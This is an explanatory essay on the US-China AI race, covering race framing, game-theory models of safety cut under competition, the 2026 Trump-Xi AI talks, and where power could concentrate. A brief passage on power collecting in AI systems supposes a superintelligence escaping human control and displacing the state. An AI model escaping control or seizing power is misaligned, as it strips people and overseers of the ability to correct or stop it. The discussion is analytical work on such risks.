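# Whether AI concentrates power or strengthens public institutions: the dispute over the AI race

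## The two claims and what they mean

The dispute over the AI race is about who will gain power from artificial intelligence (AI) and who ought to direct it. The dispute is partly scholarly but mostly political, and it arose in the 2020s as a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, built general-purpose systems that write, reason, program computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many people in industry and government describe this as an *AI race*, a competition to build more capable AI in which the rivals believe that being first brings a large and lasting advantage. On that view, winning is urgent. Others hold that the race is partly a story told by people who profit from it, and that legislatures, courts, agencies and other public institutions can direct AI toward ends that citizens choose.

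The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 gives the official American version of the first claim. It says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and security benefits. In September 2026 a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had gone further a few days earlier, saying that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", as ChinaTechNews.com reported in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

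Politicians in both parties say this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes much the same language from the Republican senator Ted Cruz, the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and President Joe Biden in his farewell address. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as competent people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite that recommendation as a sign of how far the idea has spread, and they also explain the reasons for it beyond national vanity. Some analysts expect general intelligence to lead quickly to *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The first state to have it might then hold a *decisive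 advantage*, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. If that is right, a country that came second would not recover.

Much of the vocabulary of the AI race comes from the Cold War. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union put Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Alarm in the West led the United States to found the space agency NASA, and "Sputnik moment" has since meant the shock of finding a rival ahead. The same years produced the "missile gap", John F. Kennedy's phrase for a Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist and had been inferred from bad estimates. People who talk about AI borrow from both the real space race and the mistaken missile gap. In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at an apparently much lower cost, the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".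 Six months later the administration wrote that America must win "just like we won the space race", and an observer at the investment firm Wedbush Securities told The Hill that this was "an AI arms race". Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, considers nuclear weapons a counter-productive analogy and instead proposes the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read human DNA.

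Those who hold the second claim tend to start with a different question. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, calls AI "a fight about power, not progress" and says the public should stop thinking of itself as a witness to something inevitable. In Route Fifty's *Who wins the AI race is the wrong question*, Amanda Renteria, who runs the nonprofit Code for America, asks who benefits rather than who wins. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders accept that AI sets off many arms races, in courts, hiring and scientific publishing as well as between superpowers. But they object, in Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, that the companies selling the technology profit whichever side pulls ahead. They add that governments can resist with antitrust law, protections for human rights and public alternatives to corporate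 AI.

A harsher version denies the premise that the US and China are racing for dominance. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says the story of that race "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". The critic argues that almost everyone promoting the story is in the West, that many of them stand to gain from it, and that the actual race is between companies based mostly in the United States. This is an objection to *race framing*, the practice of describing AI development as a race whether or not that is accurate. A chip maker's shareholders may gain from talk of a Chinese threat, but their gain is only weak evidence about whether the threat is real.

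### What the rivals are building

The prize is usually a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company that develops such models is a *frontier company*. A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that computers adjust during training. The computers run examples through the model, measure the error in its output, change the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. For at least a decade, as Rendall and colleagues note, training with more data and computing power has steadily improved performance. A company that wants a better model therefore tends to buy more *compute*, the chips and data centres used to train and run AI.

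That is the main reason frontier AI is expensive. A large training run can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. These chips are scarce, and a single Taiwanese company makes around 90% of the most advanced ones. Developers also run many experiments before the final run, some of which fail. After release, every answer the model gives uses more compute. All of this takes considerable electricity. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, cites the International Energy Agency's finding that data centres' demand for power rose 17% in 2025, while overall demand rose 3%. She also cites Stanford University's finding that industry produced more than 90% of that year's notable models. Universities once did much of this work, but most can no longer afford to.

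Some developers release *open-weight models*, which means they publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer can't withdraw the model afterwards or easily monitor how people use it. Open-weight release spreads the use of AI much more than the ability to make it. A hospital that downloads a model can run it, but it lacks the data centre used to train it and has to wait for a developer to release the next model.

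### Power, and the places where it can collect

In this dispute, power means control over decisions that others must live with. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, adapts a similar definition from the sociologist Max Weber, in which power is an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Defining power in terms of decisions helps to separate it from wealth. A firm that earns a fortune from a chess app decides very little for anybody else, while a firm that chooses which questions an assistant with a billion users will refuse to answer decides quite a lot, even if it loses money.

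Power of this kind can collect in a company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in autumn 2026 that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits. Austin (2026) answers in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

AI could also concentrate power in the head of a government. Trump wrote in a post that AI needs no control other than a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). This would make the check on AI depend on whoever is president instead of on the law.

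Power can also collect in one country at the expense of others. Vashistha (2026) observes in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the world outside the two superpowers has little say in how AI is built, tested or governed. This includes rich regions. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore discusses a forecast that gives Europe 5% of the world's compute and one frontier lab. Even if the leading country were an exemplary democracy, Kenyans or Belgians could still have no vote on decisions that affect them.

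Finally, power could become concentrated in AI systems themselves. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state with superintelligence might replace the present anarchy among nations with a hierarchy, and that if the system escaped human control, it might take the state's place at the top. This is the most speculative of the four possibilities, since it requires systems that pursue goals of their own and overcome people who try to stop them. Even so, Dario Amodei, head of the frontier company Anthropic, counts it among the plausible disasters, along with repression by autocratic states, in an essay covered by Semafor in *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*.

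People who warn about AI and power often have just one of these places in mind, and a remedy for concentrated power in one can increase it in another. Someone who fears Chinese dominance may want to remove every obstacle facing American companies, while someone who fears those companies may want to hand their models to the president. The places also overlap. *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* (Fortunato, 2026) describes an American state that has bound itself to a few firms whose managers answer to shareholders, and a Chinese state that has abolished the tension between public and private by merging them.

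*Power concentration* is a shift of control over important decisions to fewer people, who answer less to everyone else. It can be measured by how few people decide and by how far others can check or replace them, and the second measure is more informative. A central bank committee with a dozen members may set interest rates for a whole country, but their terms expire, they publish their reasons, and the legislature can rewrite their mandate. A ruling party may have millions of members and no procedure for outsiders to remove its leaders. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for cases at the far end of both measures, where AI lets one actor or a small group disempower most people in an order that nobody can meaningfully contest or undo. They also suggest how AI could increase concentration on both measures at once. Rulers have always needed generals and officials, and company heads have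 needed boards and executives, any of whom might refuse an order or plot to replace the leader. Loyal AI systems could do much of these people's work.

### Public is not the same as democratic

A *public institution* is a body that acts for a political community under law, such as a legislature, court, regulator, agency or public university. *Democratic control* is the ability of citizens, directly or through bodies answerable to them, to set, check and reverse decisions. Moving AI from companies to public institutions does not by itself put it under democratic control.

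A secret police force that runs on AI could be a public institution by any ordinary legal test. It could have a statute, a budget, a headquarters and warrants signed by judges, while a model used phone records, camera footage and private messages to score each resident for disloyalty and draft each morning's arrest list. (East Germany's Stasi was a ministry, which the parliament created by law in 1950.) Yet citizens could not find out what the force had decided about them, let alone reverse it. AI would make this worse because the force would need fewer officers and informers, the people who could leak a file, look away or resign. A government that took over every frontier company tomorrow might be moving toward public-spirited stewardship or toward this kind of force, and either could be called "public".

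The same gap between institutions gaining capacity and citizens gaining control appears in far more benign settings. New Jersey has given its state employees an AI assistant, which roughly 20,000 of them have used in more than 300,000 sessions, according to Route Fifty. If letters go out faster and forms have fewer errors, the state has gained capacity and residents may well be better off, though a faster agency can also deny claims faster. Residents gain control only if they can also see how an agency reached a decision, contest it and vote out the people responsible. *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a critical review on Schneier's website, makes a related criticism of his and Sanders's book. The reviewer thinks they treat government too much as a system for processing information and leave the prevention of tyranny off their list of democracy's purposes.

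Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, finds a similar omission in a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed in July 2026. It called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI so that it benefits society, but gave society no part in the steering. Austin cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured a pause in development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. Democratic control would require more than having these opinions. People would also need some means of getting what they want, or at least of making officials explain why not.

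### How both claims can be true

Whether rivals are competing for a lasting lead and whether public institutions set AI's direction are separate questions. Any answer to the first is compatible with any answer to the second.

| | Public institutions steer | Public institutions do not steer |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Congress paid for the American side of the space race, and a civilian agency, NASA, ran it. | Frontier companies compete to release stronger models while even narrow bills to regulate them fail in Congress. |
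| No race | New Jersey runs an AI assistant for its employees to get work done, with no rival to beat. | A lender's software rejects an applicant, and no agency checks how it reached the result. |

The space race is a useful example because the rivalry was fierce and public bodies still chose the goals and the budget. Some people think the AI race is also real but can still be publicly steered. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) describe two real races, one between companies and one between states, and say the second serves as an excuse for the first ("if we slow down, China wins"). They think the rivals could agree on a slower pace if each could verify that the others were keeping to it, and they want a citizens' assembly to help set that pace. Amodei also holds a version of both claims. He wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies and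 wants law to restrain the companies, including his own. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. If he is right about their speed, the race may be over before institutions start to steer it, even if they could in principle.

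## What a race is, and whether the United States and China are in one

Whether anyone can steer the AI race depends partly on whether there is one. To be racing, two people need the same finish line, a reason to want to reach it first, and a pace they chose for that reason. Two people walking fast down the same street may not be racing, since one could be late for a train and the other could like the exercise.

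Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI). By their definition, an actor races to AGI if it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly to speed up and get there before others. They also think a race must have a clear goal state. Governments constantly compare national incomes, but there is no GDP race, because no level of GDP would end it. In AI, a decisive advantage could be the finish line, because whoever held it could stop everyone else.

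In a race, rivals share a goal, expect coming first to bring a prize that coming second would not, and act mainly because they want to be first. That motive is the hardest part to judge from outside. One test is to ask what a government would do if its rival vanished. A government that had been racing would slow down, or at least spend longer on safety tests, while one that wanted AI for its own hospitals and factories would carry on much as before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect a racer to avoid rules that would slow its own developers and to try to slow its competitors, habits that are easier for outsiders to observe than motive.

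People often call the same rivalry an arms race, but that is something else. In an arms race, states build up weapons in response to each other, and the contest can go on indefinitely. Britain and Germany built battleships against each other before 1914, and neither navy expected to launch a final battleship that would settle the matter. Military spending on AI has so far been small for an arms race. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is fast growth, but $1.8 billion was about 0.2% of the whole defence request for 2024. (The figure probably misses some classified work and some software inside larger weapons programmes.)

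An innovation race has a finishing line. Two companies looking for the same drug both want the patent, and the one that files second may get nothing for years of work. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone on the same day in February 1876, and Bell got the patent. Believers in the AI race describe it as an innovation race with military and political power as the prize, which may be why people so readily call it an "arms race".

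In ordinary market competition, unlike in a race, a company can do well in second place. The second-largest airline on a route may make good money for decades, while the airline that opened the route may have gained only a few good months from being first. Much of what AI companies do from week to week, such as cutting prices or adding features, is competition of this sort, and it would be odd to call for emergency powers to win it.

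### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). They assumed that the first powerful AI would transform the world and asked how much safety the competing teams would give up to build it first.

The model has *n* teams. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety takes time and effort, so the team with the highest value of *c − s* finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' *enmity*. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and if it is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a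 disaster.

Armstrong and his colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and in equilibrium every team chooses the safety level μ/(*ne*), or full safety if that fraction is above 1. With enmity at 0.6 and capabilities ranging up to 0.6, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is one half. Four teams each choose 0.25, which raises the chance to three quarters.

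When a team cuts safety a little, it slightly improves its chance of winning, which matters more to a team that hates to lose. It also raises the risk of disaster, but the team causes a disaster only if it wins, and in a field of four it wins a quarter of the time. As the field grows, each team therefore has less reason to worry about its own recklessness, even though the winner's recklessness still matters. A large μ has the opposite effect. If teams differ greatly in skill, cutting safety seldom changes who wins, so teams are less tempted to do it.

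More teams can make the outcome more dangerous, but a third team can make it slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and enmity is very low. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and a more capable team can take more care without falling behind.

The odder finding is that teams take the most care when they know the least about capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, because it will probably lose otherwise. If all capabilities are public, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead over the second-best team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.6, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.5, while a lead of 0.6 allows complete safety. If the leader were more careful than that, the second-best team would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake.

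This doesn't necessarily count against openness between rivals, because the model only covers information about capability. Teams choose their safety levels at the same time, and none can see what another has chosen. Knowing that a rival is strong may frighten a team into rushing, but the team could become less hasty if it knew that the rival had agreed to careful testing and had actually done it.

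### A simplified game with two teams

A smaller game illustrates the role of trust more clearly, though its numbers are hypothetical. Two equal teams each choose care or haste. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is hasty, it wins. A careful winner always builds a safe AI, while a hasty winner causes a disaster with probability *p*. As in the larger model, a team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

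Two careful teams can each expect 1 − *e*/2, the average of the payoffs for winning and for losing safely. A team that is hasty alone can expect 1 − *p*. Its careful rival can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*), because it is certain to lose and gets a payoff only if the winner avoids disaster. If both are hasty, each can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*/2). With enmity at 0.6, a team's expected payoffs are as follows.

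| This team's choice | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Care, when *p* = 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Haste, when *p* = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Care, when *p* = 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Haste, when *p* = 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

When hurrying carries a 20% chance of disaster, each team does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both teams therefore hurry and get 0.56 each, although they would have got 0.70 each if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's sensible choice leaves both worse off. A promise to be careful won't help much, since each team would gain by breaking it.

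When the chance of disaster is 40%, a team no longer gains by hurrying if its rival is careful (0.60 for haste against 0.70 for care), but it still gains if its rival hurries (0.42 against 0.24). Both teams can therefore stay careful if each trusts the other to do so, but without that trust both can keep hurrying. Being careful is the better choice only if a team thinks its rival is at least 64% likely to be careful, so two teams that each put the chance at 50% would both hurry.

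More generally, haste is better than care against a careful rival only if *p* is less than half of *e*. Two governments could escape the prisoner's dilemma by coming to believe that haste is more dangerous than they had thought, or by becoming less hostile. If enmity fell from 0.6 to 0.3, even a 20% chance of disaster would make care the better choice against a careful rival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument with their own payoffs. They start from the view of people who favour racing, and give an actor 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1, because they think a race raises the risk of several catastrophes, including nuclear war. They also lower the payoff from racing alone to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, because they doubt that finishing first would bring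 complete domination.

These revised numbers support restraint only weakly, though, because an actor that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and does better if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race regardless of what happens, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. They also acknowledge that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, their table makes racing look better than it should.

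Both models leave out a good deal. They have only one round, so no team can punish a cheat later or build a reputation for keeping promises. Teams cannot inspect one another or share the winnings. They agree about the size of the danger, whereas real officials and company heads disagree about it widely. Careful testing always slows a team down in the models, but in practice it can catch faults that would have caused months of delay later. The models have a single prize, although a real company or country that finished second might catch up in a year. They also treat each team as one person, but the United States contains competing companies, a president, a Congress, and several hundred million people who would suffer in a disaster without having chosen to rush.

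### Are the two countries racing?

American leaders, including Trump and Bessent, say they are in a race, and there is little reason to doubt that they mean it. Their government also resists rules that might slow American companies and limits the sale of advanced chips to China, both of which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect of a country in a race.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" doesn't show that the American government had organised itself to run a race. The commission can't set up such a program itself. The original Manhattan Project was a secret government effort under an army general, while American frontier models come from companies that sell subscriptions to the public.

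Spending is also hard to interpret. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 put private investment in AI during 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Yet according to Transformer, Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Stanford figures leave out state spending, which matters more in China, and Wang's company sold its services to the Pentagon. Even an accurate total would not show why the money was spent, since American companies would build data centres for their paying customers even if China had no AI industry.

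China certainly has ambitions in AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* that aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama, an American open-weight model, for military use. Some Chinese companies want AGI too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a report that the head of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, had made AGI the company's primary objective.

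Chinese commentators also speak of a race. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators said American officials had asked for talks on AI in 2026 because they feared China was gaining the upper hand. As evidence, the commentators cited the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference that July. But a contest for partners is different from a contest to build AGI first, and many countries can work with both sides.

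Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes the fullest case against the idea of a race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, he concludes that neither the public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment and "concentration of relevant resources" supports the view that China was pursuing AGI as a national race. Concentration would be a sign of a race because a government in a hurry would probably pool its scarce chips and best researchers in one or two projects. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks that talk of a race is itself harmful because it creates mistrust between governments that need to cooperate.

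*The three main doctrines* quotes him as finding it plausible that AI could at some point let whoever is ahead consolidate their lead indefinitely. But his objection concerns what Chinese leaders are doing now. An American official could accept all of his evidence and still worry that Chinese leaders will change course once they see such a lead coming.

Chinese policymakers' main aim appears to be getting people and businesses to use AI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told a House committee that their goal was to put AI to work, not to achieve AGI, and that they support everything from chips to finished applications for that purpose. The State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 fit this description. They call for AI throughout industry, science, consumer goods and public services. They aim for more than 70% take-up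 of AI-equipped devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but set no target date for AGI.

Chan develops the point in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in pursuit of AGI, while Chinese developers compete to make models cheaper to run, attract more users, and build models into robots and other machines. Chan attributes this to both the industry's constraints and the government's priorities. A developer that can't get enough chips has to care about efficiency, so the Chinese emphasis on cost is only partly a choice and might fade if chips became plentiful.

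One piece of evidence suggests that choice plays a real part. The H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence in November 2026. Bessent said they had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government desperate to reach AGI first would want every good chip it could get. Passing up foreign chips to help domestic makers looks more like a plan for long-term independence. (Bessent had his own reasons to make the policy sound successful, and long-term independence would also help China in a later race.)

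Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise concluded in 2025 that there was no race to AGI yet. They observed that governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, that skilled people still moved between leading labs and countries, and that developers were giving away the parameters of many frontier models. Low government investment is weaker evidence in the United States, where private investors provide so much funding. Open-weight release is better evidence, because a developer that thought its model was a step toward ruling the world would be unlikely to let rivals download it.

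But open-weight release can help a country win a different contest. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five contests between the United States and China. Besides innovation, these include bringing AI into the military, bringing it into the economy, and shaping the technology other countries use. A free model is a good way to get foreign companies to build on Chinese technology. Most of these contests have no finish line, so they are not races under the stricter definition.

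The United States and China are clearly rivals in AI, and American leaders say they are racing. There is little evidence that Chinese leaders are racing toward the same goal, but the Chinese government is secretive and outsiders might miss a military project. Such a project would probably need enormous data centres and power supplies, which would be harder to miss.

A race can start even if only one country is willing to race at first. If American officials act as though Chinese officials are racing, Chinese officials may reasonably decide that they had better start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, and the two-team game is a simple model of it. In the game, when haste carries a 40% chance of disaster, two sides that don't want a race will still race if each has too little confidence in the other.

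### The closer race

The leading American companies fit the definition of a race better than the two countries do. Several say publicly that they want to build AGI or superintelligence, and their leaders have often predicted that it would arrive within a few years. Some have also said that whoever gets ahead early may win. *The three main doctrines* quotes material prepared for investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

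American AI companies also behave as if they are racing each other. Managers at Google declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 model beat OpenAI's models on many tests, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI and put other projects aside to improve ChatGPT. Both times, managers changed their plans in response to another American company, which would still have been a competitor if every Chinese laboratory had closed.

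Some of this is ordinary market competition. Google wants to protect its search business, and OpenAI needs subscribers. It is hard to say how much of their haste comes from fear of losing customers and how much from hope of a decisive lead. But in September 2026 Amodei said that his industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reported that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, publicly backed that view.

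One would expect people in a prisoner's dilemma to talk like this, because each would prefer that everyone be careful but none wants to be careful alone. A company that was ahead might also like a pause to preserve its lead, so the statements don't prove that the speakers are sincere. Either way, the heads of these companies soon turned to the American and Chinese governments for help.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

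Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Academics at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) thought the Beijing meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue between the two governments, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

The question for the Washington meeting was whether the United States and China might slow AI development together. Forlini (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that Altman and Amodei wanted the two countries to coordinate the pace of development, and that Altman suggested a safety deal could win both presidents the Nobel Peace Prize. Neither government was interested. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI.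 People in China also saw calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to keep the lead.

On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He was only partly right about China. Xi also rejected a slowdown, but he used the meeting to urge safeguards that would keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

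The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* added that the governments would speed up work on military crisis communications. It reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

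The two governments used different names for the technology they had agreed to discuss. The White House said both sides would call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. The Chinese notice, *Urgent* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua, uses only "artificial intelligence". The American term therefore doesn't mean that the two presidents had agreed to negotiate about systems far beyond human ability.

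After the summit, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he would rather not combine efforts with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said (ChinaTechNews, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

Before the November meeting, Bessent described a somewhat larger agenda. He expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models while continuing to compete, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meeting was warm, and Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Three days before the meeting, Trump's Commerce Department had tightened the limits on Chinese access to advanced chips.

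Bessent said on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He thought the agreement would hold however hard the two countries competed. Such an agreement would go further than the November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

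It is unclear how much the agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI covers. A drone that chose its own target in a border skirmish might not count as a major action, and a human who approved a hundred machine-selected targets in an hour would have taken part in each decision. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

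Chinese accounts of the meeting contain no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication about AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the report does not mention weapons. The longer Chinese-language report by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, also omits the agreement, though in it Trump names superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for closer cooperation. Neither report mentions the "minimum guardrails" for AI that the two leaders had agreed on, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately, since short official summaries leave things out, but an agreement that only one side has announced is a weak basis for trust.

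The talks are good evidence that both leaders see some dangers they would rather not face alone, but poor evidence that the competition has eased. Sharing test methods could make it easier for both countries to be careful, and a channel for reporting incidents could keep either from mistaking an accident for an attack. Neither measure would let officials in one country find out whether a laboratory in the other had skipped its safety tests. Personal warmth between the two presidents is a weak substitute for that kind of verification, especially since the American president has to leave office in January 2029.

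Trump refuses to slow down because, he says, the United States leads by a lot. That reason also fits badly with the theory of races. In the model of Armstrong and his colleagues, when everyone knows who is ahead, a large lead lets a team take more care and still win. If Trump is right about the lead, American developers can be more careful without any help from Xi. If he is wrong and the race is close, they have less room for care, and an agreement that both sides could verify would help them more.

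## The argument that democracies must get there first

Someone can doubt that Chinese leaders are racing to build superintelligence and still think the United States should try to build it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for trying to get there first in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would be at stake. Amodei makes a similar case but worries more about what democratic governments might do with the technology. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) lists policies for keeping the American lead.

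American officials tend to say that democracies must get there first without giving much of the argument. Bessent gave one reason in November 2026. According to AsiaOne, he called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks.

The full case has four premises:

1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage.
2. The country that is ahead can keep its lead until then.
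3. An authoritarian winner would be much worse for the world than a democratic one.
4. A democracy that won would stay democratic.

The argument depends on all four premises. A country that came second in developing a merely useful technology could recover, and a lead that rivals could erase in a few months would not protect anyone for long. If an authoritarian winner would behave much like a democratic one, democracies would have little reason to accept extra danger to beat it. And if the winning democracy turned into a dictatorship, its citizens would have gained little.

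### Would the winner have a decisive advantage?

People who expect a decisive advantage usually expect an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same even faster. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments. If AI could do all of an AI researcher's work, a company could run a huge number of copies of it day and night. Aschenbrenner expected AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman systems about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*.

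Whether such a loop would explode depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Suppose each improvement doubles the speed of AI research, and the first takes 12 months. If every improvement needs the same amount of research, the second takes 6 months, the third takes 3, and an endless series would fit into 24 months. But if each improvement needs twice as much research as the one before, the extra work cancels out the extra speed, and every improvement takes 12 months.

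With these hypothetical numbers, how much a head start matters depends on whether ideas get harder to find. Suppose two countries follow the same path, six months apart. If ideas don't get harder to find, then 22.5 months after the leader starts, it has made four improvements and its rival only one, so the leader's research runs eight times as fast. If each improvement takes twice as much work as the last, both countries have made one improvement by then, and the rival stays six months behind.

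AI has, to some extent, begun to speed up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. It is still unclear how far this acceleration will go. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

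James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, is much more doubtful in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to Rendall and colleagues, one of his reasons is that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement, production and military practice. A superintelligence might design a better submarine in an afternoon, but a shipyard would still have to build it and a crew would have to learn to use it.

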